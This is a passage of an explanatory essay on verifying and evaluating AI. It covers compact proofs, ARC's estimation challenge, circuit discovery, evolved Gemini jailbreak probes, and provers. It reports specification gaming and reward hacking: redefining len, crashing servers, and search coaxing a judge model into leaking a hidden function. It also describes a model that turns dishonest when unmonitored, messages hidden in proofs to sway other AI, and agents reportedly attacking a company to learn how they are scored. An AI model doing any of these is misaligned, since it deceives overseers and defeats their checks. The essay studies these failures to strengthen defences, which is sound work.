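Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to judge explanations rather than circuits. They rate an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy.

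Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and requires no understanding of the network.

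The researchers found a simple mechanism in the networks. The attention head gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number, so 50 gets roughly 480 times the weight of 45. The network then copies the numbers it has attended to into its answer. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

This suggests a shorter proof. Because the head takes a weighted average, the network must be right on a mixed list if it is right on certain simpler lists. To cover 12, 50, 3, 20, for instance, the proof checks lists such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 3, 50, 3, 20, which have the same maximum and last number but at most three different values. The proof needs to check at most a few hundred thousand of these simpler lists to cover all 16.8 million lists.

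Still shorter proofs also simplify the network's internal calculations. Whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof must assume to be as harmful as possible, whereas an ordinary ablation would set it to zero or an average. The results were:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
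| Best of the shortest group | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The refinement in the last row avoids a common reason that proven bounds are looser than necessary. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each separately gets 0 and −10, for a total of −10. A proof that uses the fact that both parts depend on y can combine them before taking the worst case. In the last row, that kind of knowledge doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

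The guarantees also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some of the shortest proofs assume that the head responds only to the size of a number. Among networks with the same kind of proof, those that fit this assumption more closely tended to get higher guarantees. An explanation that sounds right but is inaccurate would therefore do badly on this measure, without anyone having to judge how convincing it is.

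However, a guarantee of average accuracy does little to protect against rare failures. Under the 95.3% guarantee, the network could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the possible lists, which could include all the ones a safety team most cares about.

The method also gives weak guarantees when small errors have no known pattern. If ten unrelated errors can each be +1 or −1, their sum will typically be about 3 in size, but a proof has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst case for the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. In a network with many layers, errors could build up at many more points.

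They repeated their approach on 604 more networks that read different numbers of inputs. Wilson Wu and others later wrote compact proofs for networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. These are still toy problems, and no one has written a compact proof for anything close to a modern language model.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross's work, would give up the guarantee to avoid this problem. It looks for methods that estimate a network's behavior from its weights. Such a method can estimate that ten unrelated errors will probably add up to 3, but the estimate may be wrong.

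In ARC's *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, deduced from the network's structure rather than from running it on examples. Someone who knows only that a network picks one of ten numbers could estimate its accuracy at 10%, which is a mechanistic estimate but a very poor one. ARC has two ways to judge whether an estimate is better.

One way to judge an explanation is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable hints about the network. Another way is surprise accounting, which measures, in bits, how much coincidence remains unexplained. A check that had an even chance of succeeding adds one bit.

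ARC's smallest worked example is a ten-parameter network that finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC first checks the signs of the parameters and whether some of them exceed 1 (14 bits), then compares pairs of coefficients (4 bits) and finds two pairs that agree to about one part in 2,000 (22 bits). From these facts, ARC deduces that the network fails about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The facts total 40 bits, which plausibly matches the amount of selection needed in training, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

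Neural networks quickly become hard to understand fully as they grow. ARC more or less understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. Its 432-parameter network does the same for ten numbers, with 95.3% accuracy. Researchers worked out that several of this network's neurons track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving out one position. They used the idea to design a better network by hand, but they couldn't explain most of the original network's other neurons or estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC has made fully understanding the 432-parameter network a public challenge and says success would be a major breakthrough.

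Estimating a network's average output mathematically, without sampling, has had more success with untrained networks that have random weights. For a single ReLU unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 runs to get within roughly 0.001 of that. In deeper layers the inputs are no longer normally distributed, so the method has to pass a compact description of their distribution from layer to layer, and errors accumulate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a method beats sampling for very wide networks.

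ARC then turned the problem into a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. ARC encourages entrants to use language models, partly because it wants to know how far the models can get on a research problem with a clear score.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), the participant jamesrahenry reviewed the published methods with a language model's help. The strongest ones ran the network on carefully spread inputs instead of purely random ones. One team reduced its error by 17.6% by adding an analytical estimate partway through the network to correct its result.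 The same team's purely mechanistic entry scored about 18 times worse.

Another entrant gave the usual analytical method the exact mean and covariance at every layer, information that no real entry could have. The method would still have placed only about fifth. At 32 layers, better versions of the usual formulas would probably not be enough.

jamesrahenry reports that in nearly all the later write-ups, language model agents had run most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One entrant produced an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor. The work also produced theorems, including one showing that a set of input directions is within 0.023% of the best possible in its class, under an idealised model of the network. Some entrants focused on the scoring system instead, and the organisers removed two top scores that no published method could account for.

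For the second phase, which closed to entries in October 2026, the organisers switched from networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons to networks with 16 layers of 1,024, which suit mechanistic methods better. A good result on these random networks would still leave the harder step of extending it to trained ones.

The first phase is weaker evidence against ARC's approach than it looks, because the contest involves estimating average outputs, which sampling does well. ARC ultimately wants to estimate how often a system would do something very rare, such as undermining human control in unusual circumstances. If that happened on one input in a billion, a million random runs would almost certainly miss it. A contest on rare events would test the approach more directly.

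### Turning a network into a program

Another way to explain a network is to write a program that does the same thing. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and keep a memory between steps.

Suppose such a network has learned to add two binary numbers, starting from the last digits. Its memory is a list of decimal numbers, but those lists might fall into two tight clusters, one for "carry 0" and the other for "carry 1". The method labels the clusters with whole numbers, records how each input moves the network from one to another, and searches for a formula that fits the record. The result could be:

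```python
def step(carry, a, b):
    total = a + b + carry
    return total // 2, total % 2     # new carry, output digit
```

On 62 algorithmic tasks, the method produced a correct program for 32, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve. It derived the programs from the networks alone and learned nothing from human-written code. This matters more now than the comparison with GPT-4, which is long out of date.

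This is the circuits work closest to what FunSearch does, and a program search could take over the last step. The evaluator would run each candidate beside the network, reward it for predicting the network's next internal state, and add a bonus for short code. Rewarding correct answers alone would not be enough, because a program can give the same answers as the network by a different method. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, the central mechanism of language models.

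Once the program exists, people can read it and prove things about it with ordinary verification tools. But the proofs apply only to the program. To extend them to the network, someone would have to prove that whenever the network's memory is near one cluster, the next input moves the memory close to the correct next cluster, so that small deviations never grow into a wrong carry. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this step by discarding the network and running the program. This works for binary addition, but nobody has extracted a complete program from a network that can hold a conversation.

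### Circuits that pass and still mislead

Every test of a circuit depends on how the researchers ablate, how they measure the error, and which inputs they use. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) suggests that the greatest challenge in circuit discovery may be that different choices can lead to different circuits for the same behaviour.

In the six-part network, whether v₁ alone passes as an explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of ablation value. If the removed parts are set to 0, both v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ match the network's output on every input. If the removed parts are set to 1, the pair still matches on every input, but v₁ alone is always wrong because the five removed parts add an odd number of ones.

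Both circuits still pass under a more realistic ablation, in which the removed parts take the values they would have on some other input, whichever input is chosen. Yet neither describes the network well. Changing any one of the network's six parts from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, reverses the full network's output, but each circuit implies that most of the parts don't matter. Either circuit would mislead a safety team trying to predict the effect of editing the network, even with a proof that the circuit is faithful.

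The choice of measure can also hide differences between a circuit and the full model. Researchers often compare the scores a language model gives to two possible next words, such as "Mary" and "John". A circuit may preserve the gap between those two scores and still make a third word the most likely.

For safety, the choice of inputs is probably the most serious problem. Suppose a model answers honestly except when it finds evidence that nobody is monitoring it. If researchers use ordinary questions to look for the circuit behind its honest answers, the parts that detect monitoring may never affect the output, and the search will remove them. The circuit will then pass every test on questions of that kind. Even the guarantees from Hadad and colleagues cover only small regions around inputs that somebody chose.

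*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question whether researchers should expect a single correct explanation or accept several. For safety work, several would be fine if they all led to the same predictions about what the model will do in new situations and after new edits. The two circuits in the six-part network fail this standard, since one implies that changing v₁ will affect the output and the other implies that it won't.

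An experiment could test whether real circuits meet it. One team would train models with hidden behaviours whose mechanism it knows, such as giving false answers after a certain date. A second team, knowing nothing about the behaviours, would search for circuits using several ablation methods and measures, then predict how each model will respond to unfamiliar inputs and to changes in parts the team hasn't yet altered. The objection would be much weaker if circuits that passed the usual tests also predicted these results, including the hidden behaviour. If many circuits passed but failed to predict the hidden behaviour, a passing score would be poor evidence of safety. ACDC has fully recovered the circuits of some toy models when it used zeros for ablation, but those models had no deliberately hidden behaviours.

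## Safety problems scored by a number, and how search exploits the score

A circuit can pass a flawed test by accident. The risk is greater when a program tries thousands of candidates against one test and keeps the best, because the flaw may have raised the winners' scores. Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it used AlphaEvolve for a practical safety task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

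### A detector that reads activations

A company can have a second language model read every request its main model receives, but this may double the cost if the two are equally capable. A probe is a detector that adds very little cost. It is a small classifier whose input is the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model already computes for each token it reads.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest type of probe scores each token as w · x, where x is the token's activations and w is a list of learned weights. It averages the scores and flags the request if the average is above a threshold.

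Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, followed by 100,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with more weight on tokens that look relevant, but a large amount of code can still outweigh the request. In the researchers' tests, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts largely solved this but took 22 times the resources, so they wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

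They gave AlphaEvolve a simple attention probe as its seed program. In a single large run, it wrote and tested about 2,500 designs. The evaluator trained each one on short prompts, measured several error rates, multiplied each by a weight, and took the largest result as the score to minimise:

| Error | Weight | Attention probe | Final evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary harmless request | 200 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
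| Flags a harmless long prompt | 40 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Misses a short attack | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Misses an attack in a long prompt | 4 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The last two columns apply these weights to test results from later versions of the two probes, so they only illustrate what the search was responding to. False alarms on ordinary requests have the highest weight because almost all real requests are harmless. The attention probe's score would be 3.5, entirely because of the attacks it misses in long prompts, so a new design could improve on it only by catching more of those attacks.

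Early in the run, AlphaEvolve found a design much like MultiMax, which the researchers had developed themselves. MultiMax has several scoring units and takes each unit's highest token score instead of an average. In the example above, the highest score stays 10 however much code follows. AlphaEvolve's final design also uses the lowest scores and adds learned gates that strengthen or weaken each signal.

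### How good the evolved probe was

For the final comparison, Kramár and colleagues used a different measure, a weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table also shows two of the error rates separately. A jailbreak is a request reworded to get past a model's safeguards.

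| Detector | Test error | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the request | 2.04% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| Selected hand-designed probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 2.87% | 7.8% | 42.3% |
| Attention probe (the seed type) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% |

The probe that AlphaEvolve produced was significantly better than the attention probe but not significantly better than the one experts designed by hand, which did better in 51% of comparisons when the researchers resampled their training runs. All the probes took less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language model. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

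Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect probe. That figure describes progress during the run, but on the final measure, the drop from 3.53% to 2.53% closed only 28% of the gap to zero.

The last column shows that both evolved designs missed far more known jailbreaks than the attention probe did. The search's score left out known jailbreaks, so it did not penalize these misses.

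The ranking also depends on the weights. An earlier version of the final measure gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, the attention probe has a slightly lower error than the evolved probe (0.94% against 0.96%), even though it misses 92% of long-prompt attacks. The researchers changed the weight because the old one led to extremely high rates of missed attacks. A search program would have optimised the measure it was given, so someone had to look at the separate error rates and decide they were unacceptable.

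Kramár and colleagues think automated program search is promising for safety problems that people can frame as optimising one or more numbers, but they warn that it has a large overhead. Their usual procedure was to build an evaluator, try a small run, and check metrics that the search wasn't optimising. If those metrics lagged behind the score, they looked for the reason, fixed the evaluator and started a larger run, which often exposed new computing bottlenecks. The search replaced much of the work of inventing designs but added the work of testing the evaluator.

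### Lucky scores and missing answers

The other metrics lagged partly because of noise. A probe's measured error depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. Suppose 2,500 designs all have a true error of 3%, and their measured errors vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest measured error will be about 2%, and the search will build on that design although it is no better than the rest. If the evaluator averages nine training runs per design, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 percentage points and the lowest measured error will be about 2.65%.

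Kramár and colleagues believe that luck explains much of the large early improvement in their run. They reduced the problem by training each design several times inside the evaluator. They also tried simulating a simplified search to work out whether spending more computing power on reducing noise would be worthwhile.

The other failure was specification gaming, scoring well on an evaluator in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to improve the attack prompts they used to test their defences. In early runs, it sometimes produced text that crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, so crashes raised the score. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing response as a failed attack.

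Rewording a harmful request can make it harmless, and a detector should let harmless requests through. An attack therefore counted as successful only if it got past the detector and a separate model judged the answer harmful.

Noise and gaming need different remedies. A design that scored well by luck will probably score lower if someone measures it again, but one that exploits a faulty rule will get the same high score every time. More computing power helps with noise but may make gaming worse, because a longer search has more chances to find the fault.

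### Exploited evaluators in mathematics

The same thing happens in mathematics, where people can usually say exactly what they want. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe gaming as a frequent failure. One participant reported a program that defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A minimal version of the trick would be:

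```python
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1_000_000

def score(points):
    return len(points)     # meant to count the points found
```

An empty `LongList` gets a score of one million. The evaluator's code is unchanged, but the program has changed what `len` returns for its answer. This is the same trick as redefining `IsGreatest` in a Lean file. One fix is to copy the answer into an ordinary list before counting.

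The interface included a critique agent, a language model that checked each new experiment for known loopholes before it started. Bäuerle and colleagues found it useful, but new exploits still emerged during runs. Participants learned to start with short trial experiments and to look at pictures of the results instead of trusting the score. The study relies mainly on interviews and doesn't report how often gaming occurred or how much of it the critique agent prevented.

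Other loopholes arise when an evaluator replaces a condition on infinitely many points with a check on a few. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this problem with conditions such as positivity. If a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a program can score higher by letting the function go below zero between those points.

They avoided a similar problem in a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa puzzle, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor. Their evaluator divided the sofa into small cells and counted only those it could prove stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. The best sofa found has a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81, and they estimate its true volume at 1.84. Because the evaluator may understate a sofa's volume but can't overstate it, its errors can't give a bad sofa a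 high score.

Evaluators can also leave out cases. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve to solve the problem for every n, but the search selected programs by score alone, and they scored programs only on perfect squares, such as n = 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for perfect squares and gave inconsistent results for other values of n.

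An evaluator that relies on a language model has further weaknesses. In another of their experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to ask simple questions of a language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Testing one program took hundreds of questions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. The search found phrasings that made the model mention the function, and the programs that did this fastest came to score best. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" stopped the leak, but many of its answers were wrong.

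An unreliable model can also penalise a correct solution. In a logic puzzle with three guards, AlphaEvolve found a questioning strategy that should always win $110. The strategy won only $83 on average, because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on complicated questions. A safety team that uses a language model as a judge could face both problems at once, if the judge gives high scores to bad candidates that exploit its errors and low scores to good ones.

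Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, treats the evaluator as the mathematical specification, so changing the evaluator changes what the experiment means. In one problem, on graphs, a program might score well only because the points in the test graphs happen to be numbered in a convenient order. He therefore renumbers each test case at random several times and typically uses the worst score, or something close to it. A team developing an attack detector could do the same with paraphrases, counting an attack as caught only if the detector catches every version.

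Bérczi also ran about ten separate experiments per problem, each lasting a few hours to two days, so he could close loopholes between experiments. In a single long run, the search might have spent most of its time exploiting the first loophole it found.

### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

A proof checker avoids most of these difficulties. Its verdict has no noise, a general theorem covers every case, and persuasive wording can't influence the kernel. The kernel rejects invalid proofs, but it can't check whether a theorem states what its author intended, so it accepts correct proofs of the wrong statement.

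AlphaProof Nexus exposed several wrong formal statements by proving them. The Lean versions of two Erdős problems it solved, numbers 125 and 741(i), used natural density where the original problems said only "density". The natural density of a set is the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to it, in the limit as N grows. Some sets have no natural density because the share never settles. For numbers whose first digit is 1, it keeps moving between values near 1/9, the set's lower density, and 5/9, its upper density.

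Problem 125 asks whether a certain set has positive density. If "density" means natural density, a prover could answer "no" by showing that the share of integers up to n that belong to the set never settles as n grows, even if it always stays above 10%. With lower density, the prover has to show that this share gets arbitrarily close to zero as n grows. Tsoukalas and colleagues changed the statement to lower density for problem 125 and to upper density for 741(i), and Nexus solved both again. The original mistakes had left both problems solvable, so a failed proof would not have revealed them.

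Another case came from Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. Nexus solved a version in which the functions take real values, but Green told the team that he had meant complex values. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the complex version. People stated in Lean the claim that it was a counterexample, and Nexus proved it. The team needed Green's correction because the real-valued statement was clear and reasonable, and a careful reviewer could have approved it.

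In these cases, a successful proof led people to recheck the statement. The hundreds of Erdős statements that Nexus failed to solve did not get the same check after the run, and some may contain mistakes that make them false or unreasonably hard. A strong prover can therefore help people find bad statements, but mostly among those it proves or disproves.

### What the defences catch

No single defence covers all of these failures:

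| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics kept out of the search | Lucky scores, and gains limited to the scored cases | Flaws that the score and the other metrics share |
| Test lemmas | Definitions that give wrong answers on known examples | Errors beyond those examples, or in how the theorem uses the definition |
| Human review of the statement | Any mistake the reviewer notices | Mistakes in long definitions, or an intention the reviewer doesn't know |
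| Attempts to prove the opposite | False statements and contradictory assumptions | True statements that are too weak |

Held-out metrics are the natural defence for graded targets, but they are easily compromised. The probe search scored its candidates partly on long-prompt data, which the main comparison was meant to reserve for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected their results much, partly because the evolved design also did well on a different model with different data, but on those tasks it was about level with an ordinary attention probe. A metric also becomes less independent each time a team looks at it and redesigns the evaluator in response, so at least one metric should stay unseen until the end.

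Test lemmas apply the same idea to definitions, as when Nexus had to prove the first few terms of each number sequence from the OEIS. How well they check a definition depends on which terms are tested. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A definition that doubles each time would pass all five tests but fail at six points, which give at most 31 regions rather than 32.

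Negative examples are especially useful. The faulty definition of "even" given at the start, which makes every number even, passes the test that 4 is even but fails the test that 3 is not. For a safety property, the equivalent is to describe clearly unacceptable behaviour and prove that the specification forbids it.

Proving the opposite of a theorem "if H, then P" can mean two things. A proof that H can hold without P, like the disproofs AlphaProof returns to Nexus, shows that the theorem is false. A proof of "if H, then not P" shows, if the theorem also has a proof, that H is contradictory and the theorem applies to no real case. The Lean theorem about an agent that takes the $10 note has this second fault. Neither check would detect the faulty definition of "even", because the assumptions there are consistent and the conclusion is true.

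Human review is the only defence in the table that can compare a statement directly with what people want. It worked for the problems Nexus solved, which were few and mostly short. But it is the hardest to scale, so it makes sense to run the automatic checks first and have people review only the statements that pass.

### Would a score for honesty or harmlessness survive?

None of these studies ran a powerful search against a score for honesty or harmlessness, so we can only infer how search would exploit such a score from how other scores failed. The safest targets have an evaluator that covers every case and can err only in the safe direction, as in the sofa problem. Proving that an agent's software passes on no commands after someone presses "stop" would qualify, provided the theorem states that property correctly. Searching for a small circuit would also qualify if a verifier guarantees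 that the circuit is faithful over a whole region of inputs.

A probe's detection rate is measured on requests that experts have labeled in advance. The probe outputs only a number, which can't persuade anyone to change a label. A search can still overfit the test set, and fresh requests will reveal that, but they won't show how well the probe resists attackers who adapt to it. The evolved probe missed 28% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story, and Kramár and colleagues write that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

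A harmlessness score on its own would probably fail quickly, because a system can score well by never answering. Adding a usefulness score removes this easiest exploit, but someone must then decide how much harm a useful answer may cause. If a language model judges the harm, the search may also find wording that makes dangerous answers look acceptable.

Honesty looks even harder to score. A team could score answers to questions whose answers it knows, but this may produce a system that is truthful only on questions people can check, much as AlphaEvolve solved the tile problem only for the sizes it was scored on. The score would also measure accuracy, which differs from honesty because an honest system can be mistaken. If the team uses a language model to judge honesty, the search will favour answers that the model rates as honest, even if they are not. Honesty scores could still be useful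 for comparing a handful of systems that nobody had optimised against them, but they would probably become unreliable in a search over thousands of candidates.

To test this prediction, researchers could train a language model on invented facts, for example about the faults of a fictional product, and check that it repeats them when it has no reason to hide them. They would then have it act as a salesperson for that product. Because they know what the model learned, they could tell a lie from a mistake. A separate judge model, without access to the facts, would score each conversation for honesty.

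A program like AlphaEvolve would search for instructions to the salesperson that raise the judge's score, trying 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates in separate runs. After each run, the researchers would measure how often the winning instructions led to lies, using facts not used in the search. They would repeat the measurement several times to rule out luck, and record how often the model avoided the question.

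The honesty score would have held up under that amount of search if lies became rarer as the judge's score rose, even in the largest run. If lies became more common while the judge's score kept rising, the score would have failed, and the size of the run would show roughly how much search that took. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a stronger judge, or with the lowest score from several judges, to see whether either delays the failure. They could do the same for harmlessness, with experts assessing a sample of the answers. Even a good result would apply only to searches of similar strength, because a more capable model might find an exploit that 10,000 attempts by a weaker one had missed.

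## Whether a narrow system is needed, and whether it is safer

A stronger search finds more ways to exploit a faulty score, which is one reason to want a system that can only prove theorems. Hobson and Kosoy both argued for specialised provers after AlphaProof's olympiad result in 2024. Since then, general-purpose models have produced the most famous machine-checked proofs, so a group that builds a narrow prover today would probably get a weaker system, which would need a safety advantage to compensate.

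### A general model and a compiler

The best comparison comes from AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Gemini with AlphaProof and a shared database of proof sketches. Tsoukalas and colleagues also built a basic version without AlphaProof or the database. In this version, a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the Lean file, compiles it, reads the error messages and tries again. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment about what it learned, and the next session starts from there.

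The basic version, given 100 attempts at each problem, solved all nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved. This is a strong result because the choice of problems favoured the full system, but it doesn't show how the basic version would have done on the 344 problems that the full system failed to solve. On the six problems that the paper compares in detail, the full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic version on two and about twice as expensive on the other four.

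AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, though it searched for proofs without first training on variants of each problem, as its most powerful form does. But the basic version also solved nothing when the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller Gemini models. Feedback from Lean seems to be enough only for a model that is already very capable.

Tsoukalas and colleagues used the more elaborate system because, when they planned the project, simple loops like this did poorly on competition problems. They now describe a shift away from specialised trained systems, and they think the full system's advantage on the hardest problems may shrink as language models improve. General-purpose models also matched or beat two specialised provers in Lwin's tests on software theorems, and found the proofs about natural latents.

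The newsletter Understanding AI recounts the best-known results of 2026. In May, an OpenAI language model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September, followed by 706 more results in October and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November. Hardly anyone had predicted this pace. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

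The Riemann proof also suggests why general models do well. Alpöge says he chose the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting. The proof builds on an argument that Stepanov used on a related hypothesis, where one can count zeros with multiplicity (a double zero counts twice). Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain's length grows like √X, so it has about 1,000 links when X is one million.

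A system that has read widely in number theory can make a connection like this between distant subjects. Hobson's logic-only network would have to rediscover each subject first. But Claude didn't work alone. In a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

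### How narrow the existing systems are

None of Google DeepMind's systems is narrow in every part. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Nexus all rely on language models that have many other uses. Nexus confines Gemini to parts of a Lean file, but the same model can also write an email or plan a holiday. The surrounding program makes the system narrow, and anyone with access to the model can use it without that program.

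AlphaProof comes closest to what Hobson wanted because its network cannot hold a conversation, but it depended on Gemini for its training problems.

Someone who wanted a prover with no general-purpose model at any stage would therefore need another source of practice problems, such as Hobson's random statements. A less strict option is to let a general model write the problems, have people or programs filter them, and train a separate network on the result. That network would know much less about people than the general model, but the choice of problems might still influence what it learned to prove.

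### Two ways a prover can be safe

A prover might be safe because it is unable to do anything else. Or it might be a general-purpose model that people keep safe by checking its output and restricting what it can reach. The two approaches cover different dangers:

| Danger | Logic-only prover | General model with a checker and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| It returns a false proof | The checker rejects it | The checker rejects it |
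| It deceives or persuades people | Unlikely, because it knows nothing about them | Possible if people read what it writes |
| It attacks computers while working | Unlikely | Possible if the restrictions fail |
| It holds back a proof it could give | Unlikely, because it has no reason to | Possible, and the checker can't detect it |
| Someone misuses a correct answer | Possible | Possible, but limits on access help |
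| The theorem is not what people meant | Possible | Possible, but the model may notice |

A checker protects people from false proofs, but not from other harm a general agent might do while searching for a proof. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had attacked another company during a test, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored.

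Restrictions also work only if people apply them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. He ran a later, shorter version through `comparator`, the tool for proofs from untrusted sources, but without its sandbox, which the university's cluster doesn't allow. Andrew Sutherland's sandboxed runs at MIT gave the same verdict, and nobody has suggested that the code was malicious. But a Lean file can run code while it compiles, so skipping the sandbox would have exposed the university's computers to a hostile prover.

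Rubinstein also used Claude Code, an agent built on Claude, to run his check of the original proof. The kernel's result doesn't depend on who starts the program, though an agent could misreport what the kernel printed. He published the scripts so that others could repeat the check, and several people ran their own checks. An alignment team that used AI to operate its checkers would likewise need the checks repeated on machines the AI couldn't access.

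Safety also depends on how much of the prover's output people read. If they want only a verdict, they can check a proof, record whether it passed and delete it, learning only a yes or no. But in a 17-million-line proof, a prover that freely chose between two variable names on every line could hide 17 million bits, or about two megabytes, without making the proof invalid. A message hidden this way could influence another AI system asked to summarise the file, even if no person ever opens it.

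A logic-only prover can also do harm. Suppose someone asks whether any input can make a program write outside its assigned memory. A proof that none can helps defenders, but a counterexample is the input an attacker needs. Any prover strong enough to verify important software could find attacks on faulty software. Only limiting access reduces this danger, and it works equally well for narrow and general systems.

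### Whether better provers make other AI more capable

Kosoy expects provers to help alignment more than capability research. The main objection is that, in learning how to train a language model to prove theorems, people may also learn how to train one to reason well about other things. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad result, it also said that a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language had shown promise on the same problems.

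Kosoy replied that a computer can generate and check unlimited mathematical training data, which is much harder in other fields. The critic answered that a sufficiently good model could grade other kinds of reasoning itself, though less reliably. Keeping the techniques private, as Kosoy proposed, would help in either case, but a project that had to get computing power or staff from a large AI company would have difficulty doing so.

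In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton is less worried about direct transfer. He sees a significant possibility that mathematical reasoning improves other abilities, but expects the effect to weaken at the superhuman level, where progress depends more on intuitions specific to one branch of mathematics. He points out that specialised mathematical skill seems to transfer poorly in people, and that transfer in machine learning is generally worse. He takes indirect effects more seriously. A company that pursues superhuman mathematics will probably make general discoveries about machine learning and gain prestige, and both make it easier to build other capable systems.

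How a developer trains the prover may matter more than how good it gets. One commenter on Hilton's essay suspected that the olympiad results of 2025 came from models that had learned to check informal proofs, and Hilton agreed that formalisation hadn't driven them. If reliable checking of informal arguments is what produces superhuman mathematics, the same method might work in software engineering and so speed up AI research. Lean's kernel can check only formal statements. That limit is an advantage of a dedicated formal prover, but it benefits the world only if using such a prover leads companies to develop the informal method more slowly, and they have plenty of other reasons to develop it.

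Another commenter used the Curry–Howard correspondence to argue that a superhuman prover would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. If a proof is a program of a given type, a system that can prove anything provable can also write a program of any type that has one. That is true, but a type may say very little about the program:

```lean
def sortA (l : List Nat) : List Nat := l

def sortB (l : List Nat) : {r : List Nat // r.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)} :=
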